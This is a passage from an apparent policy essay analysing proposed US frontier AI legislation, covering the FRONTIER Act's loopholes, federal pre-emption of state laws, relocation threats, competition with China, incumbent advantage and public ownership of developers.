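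The text has weaknesses that a friendly administration could exploit:

- A verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the example developer's model brings $20 billion of benefits and carries $1 billion of expected harm, it passes, even though two more months of tests would remove the harm for much less than $1 billion.
- The developer chooses its own verifier from those with a licence, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.
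- The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, but could not lower them.
- If the US attorney general sued over a breach of the verification rules, a state's case on the same breach would have to stop. A cheap federal settlement could then end it for good.

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report a danger to the Under Secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop their employer from dismissing them.

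Supporters of pre-emption argue that different rules in every state waste money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So far the state laws are fairly similar, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. The cost could grow if other states passed different rules, though the companies that would pay most of it have billions in revenue.

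Opponents fear that a weak federal law would stop states from trying anything better. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling", and his group ran advertisements against pre-emption in Trahan's home state. The criticism had some effect. A policy director at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act for its narrower override of state law and its auditing rules, according to Capitol Releases.

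A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is safer against capture than a ceiling, because a company would have to win over authorities in California, New York and Illinois as well as the federal agency. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year to publish their frameworks, so if it overrode state laws at once, there could be months when neither state nor federal duties were in force.

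It does preserve laws that apply to everyone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, would probably survive.

### Would developers move?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within two days he said it had no plans to leave.

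Moving the head office would achieve little, because these laws mostly depend on where a company does business. The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its model there. To escape them, the developer would have to give up its European customers. If those customers bring in a fifth of its $30 billion revenue, and half of that is profit, leaving would cost it $3 billion a year to avoid delays that cost $1 billion. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence of the EU market the "Brussels effect". When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls and restored the service within about a month.

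Companies sometimes delay or withhold a product. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months later than elsewhere, and in 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe. Customers there had fewer tools for a time, but neither company left the market.

Staff are hard to move. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, found in 2021 that ten cities were home to about 70% of American inventors in computer science, and that inventors became more productive when they moved to a larger cluster. A developer that left San Francisco would risk losing the people who make it valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their head offices there. Data centres are easier to locate elsewhere. Developers already put many of the largest in states such as Texas and Tennessee, where land and power are cheaper, but renting computers in Texas doesn't exempt a developer from California's law.

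Economists have studied relocation most closely in polluting industries. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed this research in 2017 and found that strict environmental rules had measurable but small effects on trade, jobs and the location of factories. Other factors, such as transport costs and closeness to customers, mattered more. The effects are larger within a country. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under strict air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to other counties, although some of those jobs moved to the other counties.

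Those factories could escape a rule by moving and still sell to the same customers, but AI developers usually can't. The relocation argument is stronger for models that a company never sells. If a country regulated training only within its borders, training runs might well move abroad. SB 53 reduces this risk by requiring a developer's framework to cover its internal use of models too.

### Would foreign rivals win?

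The Trump administration has made beating China the main aim of its AI policy, as CSIS explains. China does regulate its AI companies, but the tests it requires deal mostly with banned content. A Chinese developer could therefore skip the tests in the example more easily than an American one.

How much a rule reduces a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and every release has to wait two months. Their lead in products on sale would fall to four months and stay there, because they can train the next model while testing the last. A rule that slowed research would do more damage. If it cut the pace of research by 10%, the lost time would add up to six months after five years, eliminating the lead.

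In the example, if foreign rivals captured a quarter of the $500 million, American developers would together lose a modest $125 million in sales per release, against $1 billion of expected harm avoided. Some safety rules also protect their lead, since better security makes a model's weights harder to steal.

An American court can do little to a foreign developer that publishes its model weights and has no office or assets in the United States. If such models become as dangerous as the leading American ones, domestic rules will prevent a smaller share of the risk. Governments would then need an agreement with China, which would be easier to ask for if the United States already applied similar limits at home.

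### Entrenched firms, existing law and public ownership

Some critics expect safety rules to protect large companies, as licensing can. There is some evidence for this from Europe's data protection law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites dropped many of their smaller technology suppliers after the law took effect, while Google's share grew.

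That law applies to almost every business, however small, whereas SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's main duties start at $50 million, but only for developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Those developers can afford an audit. The critics' point would be much stronger if legislators lowered the thresholds or gave established developers a say in who gets a licence.

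Others think existing law is enough. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has argued that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development. California's suit against OpenAI shows that old laws can work quickly. They are also hard for a single industry to repeal, because laws that protect every consumer have many defenders. But these laws mostly apply only after someone has been harmed, so a company that skips its safety tests and gets lucky learns that skipping them is profitable.

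The opposite criticism is that no rule can contain the profit motive. Its supporters can point to the shrinking of SB 1047, the low fines and the promises that companies withdrew. Some, including the campaign groups suing five developers, want a halt to development. A halt would be simpler to police than a testing rule, because a very large training run needs a very large data centre. But it would threaten all of the industry's future growth rather than two months of sales, so companies would spend far more to overturn it, and other countries would have to join.

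Others want public ownership, which would remove shareholders' pressure, but government bodies have their own reasons to hurry. In January 1986, managers worried about NASA's launch schedule overruled engineers' warnings, and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing seven people. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities were more likely than private ones to violate environmental laws, and less likely to be penalised for it.

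Partial ownership would also recreate the old offshore regulator's problem. If the US government held a tenth of the example developer's shares, $50 million of the gain from skipping the tests would belong to the Treasury.
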